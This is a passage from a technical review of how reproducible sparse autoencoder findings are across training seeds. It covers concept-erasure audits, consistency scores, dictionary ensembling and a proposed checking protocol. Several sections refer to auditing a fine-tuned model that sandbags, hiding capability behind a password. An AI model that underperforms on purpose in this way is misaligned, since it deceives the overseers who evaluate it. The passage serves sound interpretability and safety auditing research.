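5. Repeat with random latents, and count the concept as recovered if a detector finds it in at least 20 percentage points more images with the selected latents, and the difference in detector scores is statistically significant.

Shi and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the places. The concept came back in 22 combinations with one rule, 37 with the other, and 40 with at least one of the two. Those 40 included 26 of the 28 combinations for objects and nudity, but only 14 of the 39 for artistic styles and copyrighted content.

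They describe these results as exploratory, partly because they had reused the test scenes during development. In a fresh test with the intervention fixed in advance, they tried to recover cats after erasure with one method, UCE. The detector found a cat in 7 of 48 images, compared with none of 48 when they used random latents. This 15-point difference fell short of their 20-point margin. In the original test, the detector had found cats in 76% of images.

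Shi and colleagues trained three SAEs for each of 134 audits, about 400 in total, but no two differed only in the seed. Their full design would have favored latents that were stable across several seeds, but they dropped this part because they judged that its likely benefit did not justify the resources required.

An earlier version of the audit for cats and UCE varied how long one dictionary was trained, which is the closest this work came to a retraining test. The explained variance ranged from 47% to 78%, while the success rate stayed between 77% and 89% with no clear trend. The result therefore did not depend on good reconstruction by that dictionary, but it could still change with a new seed.

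The recovery may survive a new seed, because at each place the ten latents contribute only through the weighted sum of their directions. Another dictionary could divide the difference between "cat" and "dog" among other latents whose weighted sum points in almost the same direction. In the circuit experiments described earlier, steering vectors averaged over many latents were more stable than the latents themselves, although that test varied the prompts, not the dictionary.

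### A catalogue of reasoning steps retrained five times

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) used very small SAEs to list the kinds of reasoning step that language models take. They averaged a model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning and trained a TopK SAE on the averages. For each latent, a language model read 100 of the sentences that activated the latent most strongly and 100 random sentences from the same group, then described their role in the reasoning.

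They made such catalogues for nine models and tested one SAE for seed dependence. It had 15 latents and was trained on layer 16 of ORZ-7B, a model trained to reason by reinforcement learning. They retrained the SAE with five seeds and used the Hungarian algorithm to match latents in all ten pairs of runs. On average, 93.3% of the latents had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.7, and the mean cosine similarity was 0.886.

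In a dictionary of 15 latents, a 93.3% match rate means that an average of one latent per comparison has no match. If every latent had the same independent chance of matching, all 15 would match in only about 36% of comparisons. If the same latent failed every time, the other 14 would always match. The average doesn't distinguish these cases, which matters to anyone who wants to use the whole list.

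Several things make so small a dictionary an easy case:

- *Each latent gets many examples.* Venhoff and colleagues assume that a sentence involves one to three kinds of step. If that many latents are active at a time, each is active on 7% to 20% of sentences on average. In the GPT-2 SAEs of Gerasimov and colleagues, with 64 of 16,384 latents active, the average is 0.4% of tokens.
- *The dictionary has no room for detail.* Activations in these models have more than a thousand entries, so 15 latents can cover only the patterns that account for the most variation. Venhoff and colleagues compare the method to clustering.
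- *Averaging removes fine distinctions.* Many of the rarely reappearing latents in GPT-2 responded to the spelling of single words, and averaging over a sentence largely hides such differences.

The high match rate therefore gives no reason to expect the same of Goodfire's SAE, which has more than 4,000 times as many latents.

The researchers also set the number of categories when they chose the dictionary size. Venhoff and colleagues tried sizes from 5 to 50, and their quality score kept rising with size but levelled off at around 10 to 20. Training with five seeds at size 15 can show that the 15 latents tend to learn similar directions each time, but not that the model has 15 kinds of reasoning step. The check also compared only directions, so it doesn't show whether the language model would describe each new SAE's latents in the same way.

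### Finding something and finding nothing

Researchers can often confirm an audit's finding without the SAE. An auditor who suspects Cedar because of its latents can train it on one correct answer to a test question and see whether its score rises sharply. When Taylor and colleagues did this with a set of hacking challenges, Cedar's accuracy rose from 31% to 59%, nearly the same as with the password (58%). This evidence doesn't depend on any dictionary, so retraining the SAE with a new seed wouldn't change it. The test isn't perfect, because harmless models sometimes improved too. One went from 28% to 98% at noughts and crosses.

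In the erasure audit, the detector found a bicycle in every test image for four of the erasure methods when the selected latents were used, and in none when random latents were used. These images show that the edited models could be made to produce what the detector counts as bicycles, which remains true even if the SAEs are retrained.

Showing that a model kept the concept after the edit is harder, because the added directions come from the original model. Shi and colleagues added an early version of their cat directions while the edited model was generating images of dogs. A cat appeared in 29 of 40 images, compared with 2 of 40 without the directions, so the added directions can supply much of the concept themselves. Repeating the audit with new seeds would not resolve this, because every dictionary would still supply information from the original model.

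Failing to find a latent for a behaviour is much weaker evidence than finding one. Paulo and Belrose describe a common hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which would let researchers check, for example, that it will never lie. That check requires a complete list. Even if no latent in one dictionary represents lying, training with another seed might produce one, since some easily interpreted latents appear in only one of several runs.

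A relevant latent can also be present but inactive. For example, a dictionary may have a general latent for words that start with "L" and a specific one for "lion", and only the specific one may be active on "lion". This is one reason Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, warn against treating an inactive latent as a sign that the information is absent.

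In the erasure audit, other methods did overturn negative results. One of them, the mean difference, used no SAE and instead added the average difference between the original model's activations on the two kinds of prompt. The table gives the average percentage of test images in which the detector found the concept when the second rule was used to choose places.

| What Shi and colleagues added | Objects | Styles | Copyrighted content | Nudity |
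|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected SAE latents | 68 | 24 | 17 | 66 |
| Mean difference, without an SAE | 20 | 37 | 4 | 18 |
| Random SAE latents | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The SAE did better than the mean difference on everything except styles. For Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner, the SAE recovered the style in none of 14 combinations. The mean difference recovered it in nine, though those images had the brushwork without the composition. A method that learns a new input word from 25 pictures of the concept recovered 56 of the 67 combinations, compared with 22 for the SAE under the first rule. Shi and colleagues conclude that a failed SAE audit is never proof that the concept is gone.

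### How many dictionaries a search needs

Suppose that one training run produces a latent for some property with probability p. If runs with different seeds are independent, at least one of n runs produces it with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of appearing in one run | Found in two runs | Found in five runs | Found in ten runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 2 |
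| 50% | 75% | 97% | 99.9% | 5 |
| 20% | 36% | 67% | 89% | 14 |
| 5% | 10% | 23% | 40% | 59 |
| 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 299 |

The calculation depends on how the chance of reappearing, p, varies between latents, as well as on its average. If every latent has p = 0.5, five runs find 97% of them. If half have p = 1 and the other half have p = 0, the average is still 0.5, but five runs find only 50%, and more runs don't increase that share. For any given average, variation in p lowers the share found. That variation can be wide, as the reappearance probabilities in GPT-2 showed.

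Reappearance rates measured from one dictionary are also too optimistic for this purpose, because that dictionary is more likely to contain the latents that appear often. Suppose 100 possible latents appear in every run and another 1,000 each appear in 10% of runs. A typical dictionary contains 100 of each kind, and these 200 latents have an average 55% chance of reappearing in another run. Five runs would find all 100 of the first kind but only about 410 of the second, or 46% of the total. Applying the 55% rate to every latent would give an estimate of 98%.

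An auditor who had examined eight of Paulo and Belrose's nine dictionaries for Pythia 160M would still find about 11,500 unfamiliar latents in the ninth, or 35% of it. Some may be of little interest, but the auditor can't know that without looking at them.

The formula also shows what an unsuccessful search can rule out. To have at least a 95% chance of being found in n runs, a latent needs

p ≥ 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

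An audit that uses one dictionary has a 95% chance of including a given latent only if that latent appears in at least 95% of training runs. With five independently trained dictionaries, the latent must appear in at least 45% of runs, and with ten, at least 26%. Finding nothing in five dictionaries is therefore still weak evidence against a latent that appears in one run in five.

This assumes that the auditor would recognise the latent every time it appeared, and that the training setup can produce it. Goodfire trained its SAE on the original Llama, before the red team's fine-tuning. If fine-tuning gave Cedar a new internal signal for sandbagging, retraining the SAE on the original model might never produce a latent for it, whatever the seed.

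### Public collections that share a seed

Large SAEs are expensive to train, so researchers often use ones that others have released. An October 2026 survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues covers 138 studies of SAEs in language processing. At least 64 of them used or compared existing dictionaries to describe what a model represents.

The survey lists weak, moderate and stronger evidence for four kinds of claim, including claims about what a latent means and what role it plays in the model. The list doesn't include retraining the dictionary, although the survey elsewhere discusses whether latents recur across runs and cautions that recurrence alone doesn't validate their meaning. The survey also doesn't count how many studies tested their findings with another seed.

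A researcher who can't train a second SAE can be misled by using another from the same public collection, because the two may share a seed. Paulo and Belrose learned from Google DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Another group had matched latents between Gemma Scope SAEs on neighbouring layers and found good agreement. Paulo and Belrose think this result probably depends on the shared seed.

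Two SAEs of the same shape normally start with the same weights if they share a seed, so latent 500, for example, starts out pointing in the same direction in both. Training may leave the two versions of a latent close together, as it mostly seems to have done for the latents Noël compared, even though the training settings differed.

If an auditor finds a suspicious latent in one Gemma Scope SAE and a close match in another of the same width but different sparsity, the match shows that the latent survives a change in sparsity. Both SAEs started from the same weights, so the match doesn't show that the latent would also appear from different ones.

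SAEs of different widths can't start from identical weights, because their weight matrices have different shapes. Agreement between them is therefore somewhat better evidence that a finding would survive a new seed than agreement between SAEs that started from the same weights. It still doesn't isolate the effect of the seed, because the width changes too. Disagreement is informative in either case. If a latent has no counterpart even in an SAE that started from the same weights, an auditor has little reason to expect one in an SAE that started from different weights.

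## Proposed checks and what each would catch

Two dictionaries can agree simply because they share a seed, so researchers need to test whether a result survives retraining with a different one. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. Proposed checks for SAEs include scoring consistency, comparing ablation effects, resampling test documents, and pooling dictionaries from several runs. None covers every kind of claim, and researchers disagree about whether consistency should be a goal.

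### A consistency score for whole dictionaries

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should routinely report how well dictionaries from separate training runs agree. Their score is the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or PW-MCC. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to pair the latents of two dictionaries one to one, then averages the size of the cosine over all pairs:

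PW-MCC = (1/m) Σ |cos(dᵢ, d′ᵢ)|

Here m is the number of latents, dᵢ is the direction of latent i in one dictionary, and d′ᵢ is the direction of its partner in the other. A score of 1 means the two dictionaries have the same directions, apart from their order, length and sign.

Song and colleagues trained seven types of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. For each type, they tried several settings and kept the one with the highest PW-MCC over three runs. TopK SAEs reached about 0.80 with a well-chosen setup, so a typical setup would probably score lower. Latents that were active more often had closer matches in other runs.

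| Activations per million tokens | Latents | Average cosine with partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to 2.4 | 127 | 0.51 |
| 2.4 to 54 | 2,542 | 0.74 |
| 54 to 1,200 | 10,013 | 0.84 |
| 1,200 to 26,700 | 3,548 | 0.89 |
| 26,700 to 592,200 | 33 | 0.96 |

Latent pairs with higher cosines also had more similar explanations. A language model rated the similarity of each pair's explanations from 1 to 10, and the ratings averaged 8.3 for pairs with a cosine above 0.58 and 1.7 for pairs below about 0.11.

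Song and colleagues used artificial data to compare consistency with correctness. With 16 known features in eight dimensions, TopK SAEs of the right size matched the true directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for ReLU SAEs. PW-MCC rose with this recovery score during training and ended at a similar value, but the two scores diverged when the number of latents was wrong.

| True features | Latents | Average cosine with the true features | PW-MCC between runs |
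|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 160 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| 800 | 80 | 0.75 | 0.60 |

In the first row, the recovery score covers only the 80 true features, while PW-MCC averages over all 160 latents. A dictionary can therefore contain a good copy of every true feature and still have a mediocre PW-MCC because of its spare latents.

Song and colleagues also adapt a theorem under which two TopK SAEs must learn the same directions. It requires that the SAEs reconstruct activations perfectly and that no two sparse sets of coefficients produce the same activation. It also requires a particular set of k · C(m, k)² examples, where C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from m. For 16,384 latents and k = 20, that is about 10¹³³ examples. The theorem helps explain why TopK SAEs can be consistent, but nobody can use it to certify a real dictionary.

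PW-MCC requires at least one more full training run, plus the matching. Its main weakness is that it is an average, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that 80% of latents recur. If 70% of pairs have a cosine of 0.97 and 30% have a cosine of 0.40, the score is 0.80. Song and colleagues recommend breaking the score down by how often latents are active. Patil and colleagues report the shares of pairs above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 alongside the average, which takes no extra training or matching.

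### Ablation effects beside cosines

PW-MCC doesn't measure when latents are active, so a study that ablates latents should also report how many pairs pass a functional test such as Li's output test. This takes more computing time and covers only the latents someone has already chosen.

Li first checked the test on altered copies of each SAE. The copies had renumbered latents and rescaled weights but computed exactly the same function, so every pair should pass, and all 640 did in each setting. This check needs no training and would catch mistakes in the matching code.

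Li's confidence intervals show how much the pass rate would vary with another sample of latents from the same SAEs. For SigLIP, the interval is 38% to 45%. This doesn't include the variation from training new SAEs, but Li's counts for each SAE give a rough idea of it. The pass rate ranged from 37% to 46%, depending on which of the five SAEs the original latents came from.

### Resampling the documents

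The texts used in a comparison also affect the result. Suvorikova and colleagues estimate how much with a bootstrap. They repeatedly sample whole documents from the test set with replacement and rerun all the comparisons on each sample. Using the same sample for every pair of SAEs preserves the dependence between the comparisons.

One study tested whether the dictionaries of five small TopK SAEs for TinyStories-1M, a language model trained on children's stories, disagreed more on stories about family than on stories about animals. To measure disagreement between two dictionaries, the researchers gave each latent a weight proportional to its average squared coefficient. They then looked for a way to assign all the weight in one dictionary to latents in the other with a low average mismatch, where the mismatch between two latents is 2(1 − ρ) and ρ is their co-activation. The average mismatch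 was 1.028 for animals and 1.054 for family, a difference of about 0.026.

| Source of uncertainty | SAEs | 95% interval for the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Documents only | 5 | 0.0228 to 0.0300 |
| Training seeds only | 5 | 0.0159 to 0.0369 |
| Documents and training seeds | 20 | 0.0217 to 0.0305 |

The interval for seeds is nearly three times as wide as the one for documents, because the standard error from seeds is about twice as large (0.0038 compared with 0.0018) and an estimate based on only five seeds needs a larger multiplier. A researcher who resampled only the documents would have been far too confident about what a new set of SAEs would show.

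Resampling documents needs no extra training, but it holds the trained SAEs fixed, so its intervals don't include variation between seeds. The intervals can also understate the uncertainty from the choice of documents. In simulations, 95% intervals contained the true value 94.5% to 95.5% of the time, but much less often when a few rare documents had a large effect. This is a particular concern for audits, which often look for rare behaviour.

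### Pooling latents from several runs

Another approach is to combine several dictionaries. In *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2025) combined eight SAEs in two ways. In *naive bagging*, they trained the SAEs from different starting weights and averaged the reconstructions. This is equivalent to one large dictionary containing all the latents, with each coefficient divided by eight. In *boosting*, they trained each SAE on whatever the previous ones had failed to reconstruct. They compared both methods with a single SAE that had as many latents as all eight together.

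| Gemma 2 2B | Explained variance | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| One large SAE | 0.948 | 0.27 |
| Naive bagging | 0.974 | 0.63 |
| Boosting | 0.995 | 0.58 |

Stability here is the average cosine between a latent and its nearest neighbour in any of four other runs. For an ensemble, those four runs contain 32 SAEs, which makes a close match easier to find. If a latent has a 10% chance of appearing in any one SAE, the chance of finding it in at least one is 34% with four SAEs and 97% with 32, even though no single training run is more reproducible.

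Bagging also makes ablation less effective. If all eight SAEs contain nearly the same latent, ablating one copy removes only about an eighth of the combined contribution. In a test of spurious correlation removal that ablated 20 latents, bagging scored 0.003 to 0.021 across four pairs of professions, compared with 0.006 to 0.047 for the large SAE and 0.013 to 0.066 for boosting. Gadgil and colleagues suggest that bagging produced more than 20 similar latents for gender, so the test left some in place. When they used a single latent to detect concepts, the confidence intervals of both ensembles overlapped with the large SAE's on all four datasets.

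Gerasimov and colleagues remove the duplicates:

1. Collect the latents of several independently trained SAEs, and skip any whose decoder cosine with a latent already in the pool is at least 0.7.
2. Estimate each remaining latent's reappearance probability from the same SAEs.
3. Build a new dictionary from the 16,384 latents with the highest probabilities.
4. Train it briefly, on about 2 million tokens.

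The new dictionary explained nearly as much variance as a standard one and scored similarly on SAEBench. A modest number of source SAEs was enough to exclude most of the latents that rarely reappeared.

| | Standard SAE | Pooled SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.656 | 0.673 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.818 | 0.850 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 20 latents | 0.269 | 0.258 |
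| Targeted probe perturbation, 20 latents | 0.107 | 0.090 |

Only the gain in automated interpretability is clearly larger than the noise in the test, judging by the minimum reliable differences Chanin measured on another SAE.

The final training step made some latents less reproducible, so researchers should measure again afterwards how often latents reappear across runs. More importantly, this method deliberately discards latents that appear in few runs. That suits a researcher who wants to publish descriptions that others can reuse, but an auditor searching for a rare warning sign should examine the discarded latents too.

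### Should dictionaries agree?

Song and colleagues argue that cumulative science needs consistent latents. If every training run produces a new set, researchers have to describe the latents again each time and can't easily build on each other's circuits. They also point out that steering, unlearning and bias removal already assume the targeted latents are stable. When the training data are private, agreement between runs may be one of the few signs outsiders have that a latent isn't an accident.

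Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is better viewed as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" than as a complete list of the features a model truly uses. They see the search for features as a way to find useful categories in activation space, which can be divided further. On this view, one dictionary may have a single latent for legal citations while another has separate latents for countries and courts, without either being wrong.

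Song and colleagues reply that a useful decomposition is more useful when its parts are stable. They accept a single run for exploration, but want researchers to measure stability before making claims about causes or safety. They tell those who care more about circuits than latents that a circuit is hard to validate if its latents change from run to run.

Song and colleagues' 0.80 and Paulo and Belrose's 42% conflict less than they seem to. The 0.80 is an average cosine similarity from settings chosen for consistency, while the 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict test on both encoder and decoder. The two groups do disagree about SAE types. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, and Paulo and Belrose found the reverse. Differences in how many latents are never active may explain part of this disagreement.

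Researchers still disagree about which claims need consistent latents. Claims about named latents do, but Flovik's suppression curves suggest that a claim about the model may not. Consistency is also a poor goal on its own, because the most consistent SAEs in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison had some of the worst reconstruction.

### Consistency from a shared starting point

A constraint on training can also make dictionaries agree without making them more correct. Archetypal SAEs, which Thomas Fel and colleagues proposed in 2025, restrict each direction to a weighted average of representative activations found by clustering, sometimes with a small correction. Fel and colleagues reported that this made dictionaries more stable across runs.

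In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) found that every run had started from the same cluster centres, so the directions were identical before training. They then started ordinary TopK SAEs from the same centres. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average cosine of matched latents, and R² measures how well the SAE reconstructs the activations.

| | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: R² | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: R² |
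|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal SAE, shared start | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Ordinary SAE, shared start | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

The ordinary SAEs with a shared start agreed best, so the restriction on directions can't have produced the agreement. When Brzozowski and Chung gave archetypal SAEs different random starts, the distance between two runs fell from about 0.88 to 0.35 over 50 million tokens, while for ordinary SAEs it fell to 0.17. These experiments used one class of images and one layer of one language model, with untuned settings. But Gerasimov and colleagues also failed to get competitive reconstruction from archetypal SAEs on text.

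Brzozowski and Chung describe a second way to get misleadingly high agreement. If activations have a large average, directions close to that average have high cosine similarities with each other, whatever they represent. Subtracting the average activation reduced the average cosine similarity between cluster centres for Pythia-160M from 0.36 to 0.002.

Counting agreement only between runs that start with different dictionaries would answer this objection. Brzozowski and Chung propose plotting the distance between dictionaries throughout training. If the distance starts high and falls, training on the data has made the dictionaries more similar. If it is zero from the start, the comparison hasn't tested anything. Song and colleagues varied the starting weights, so a shared start doesn't explain their 0.80 agreement. In their tests on artificial data, this kind of agreement was linked to correct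 recovery.

Independent runs can converge on the same mistake, as all three dictionaries did in Delisle and Tan's subject-verb experiment. Convergence shows that the data and the training objective favor a solution, but researchers need other evidence that the model uses it.

A team that often retrains its SAE could start each run from the same initialization to keep most of its latent descriptions valid, as long as it doesn't present the resulting agreement as evidence that its findings survive a change of seed.

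### A protocol for a small study

The following protocol combines these proposals. None of the papers describes it in full, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It assumes that a researcher can train five dictionaries and wants to test the claim that a model represents whether a subject is plural and uses this to choose the verb form.

| Step | In the example | Claims it mainly protects | What it would catch |
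|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the claim and the pass criterion in advance | Edits to the selected latents must switch the verb in at least 20% of test sentences, with at least four of five dictionaries | All four kinds | A threshold chosen to fit the results |
| 2. Train from independent starting weights | Five SAEs, with the distance between them recorded from the first step | A named latent or a selected set | Agreement inherited from a shared start |
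| 3. Let each dictionary select its own latents | The same rule picks five latents from each SAE | A selected set or the model | A selection that works with only one dictionary |
| 4. Report the spread over seeds | All five success rates, not just the average | Aggregate scores and effect sizes | A number that depends on one lucky run |
| 5. Add a random-dictionary control | An SAE with frozen random directions goes through the same steps | Aggregate scores and selected sets | Results that don't require learned directions |
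| 6. Test the claim once without an SAE | Add the average difference between plural and singular activations | The model | Errors that all the dictionaries share |

Shorter training runs would save money but could bias the study. Good benchmark scores often need far less data than reproducible latents do, so Ghosh and colleagues recommend choosing the amount of data to suit the goal. Short runs may be enough to test a claim about reconstruction, but they would make individual latents look less reproducible than they are after full training.

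The selection rule in step 3 should first exclude the dominant component, and the test should not include sentences used for selection. If the claim is about a named latent, the researcher should also find its counterpart in each of the other four dictionaries and compare the ablations. Rerunning the selection separately in each dictionary could pick a different latent that happens to have the same effect.

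Suppose the five success rates are 34%, 32%, 29%, 38% and 12%. Four of the five reach 20%, so the claim passes. The average is 29%, with a 95% interval from about 17% to 41% if the results are roughly normally distributed. The study therefore supports the claim that these latents affect the verb, but only roughly measures how much. Resampling the test sentences for each dictionary would show whether the 12% could be due to which sentences were sampled.

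Testing five dictionaries also leaves considerable doubt about whether the next one would pass. If all five pass, we can be 95% confident only that more than 55% of such dictionaries would. If four pass, the figure drops to 34%. Comparing the dictionaries in pairs doesn't remove this doubt. It gives ten comparisons, but each dictionary appears in four of them, so one bad run can affect 40%. Suvorikova and colleagues handle this by leaving out one SAE at a time and recalculating the result.

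The last two steps can change what the researcher can claim. If the random dictionary also switches the verb in 30% of sentences, the experiment gives no reason to credit the learned directions with the effect. The claim about the model could still be true, and the test without an SAE might support it. If all five dictionaries fail but adding the average difference switches the verb, the layer probably carries the information and the selection rule may have missed it. A test like this could have exposed the shared error in Delisle and Tan's original rankings.

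### When only one public dictionary exists

For very large models, a researcher may have only one public SAE and no way to train another at the same scale. Steps 1 and 6 still work. A basic version of step 5 also works, because shuffling the SAE's decoder directions or replacing all its weights with random ones requires no training. The researcher can also resample documents. Together, these checks can support a claim about the model, or about this particular set of weights, but they can't show that a named latent would reappear with a different seed.

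A latent's description gives some indication of whether the latent will reappear under a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues gave GPT-5 only the descriptions of latents from one GPT-2 dictionary, along with 100 labelled examples. It distinguished latents that rarely reappear from those that nearly always do with 88% accuracy. However, the test set contained equal numbers of each, while the dictionary had about five times as many of the reproducible kind. If the accuracy were 88% for both kinds, only about 58% of the latents flagged as unstable would really be unstable, even without counting latents that fall between the two groups. A description about spelling is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't establish that a latent is unstable.

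How often a latent is active is also an imperfect predictor of whether it will reappear with a different seed. Frequently active latents had closer partners on average in Song and colleagues' experiment, but Paulo and Belrose found a significant number of orphans that were active more often than typical shared latents.

A better option, if the researcher has enough compute, is to train a few smaller SAEs on the same layer from new starting weights. Finding a close counterpart in several of them is good evidence that the latent doesn't depend on the public SAE's seed. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that it does, because a smaller dictionary may not have room for a specific latent. Continuing to train the public SAE with a new data order isn't an adequate substitute, because every copy would start from the same directions.

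Other SAEs in the same public collection may share a seed, as those in Gemma Scope do. If the documentation doesn't give the seeds, researchers should ask the publisher. Publishers could make this check much easier by releasing even one additional SAE with a different seed for each model.
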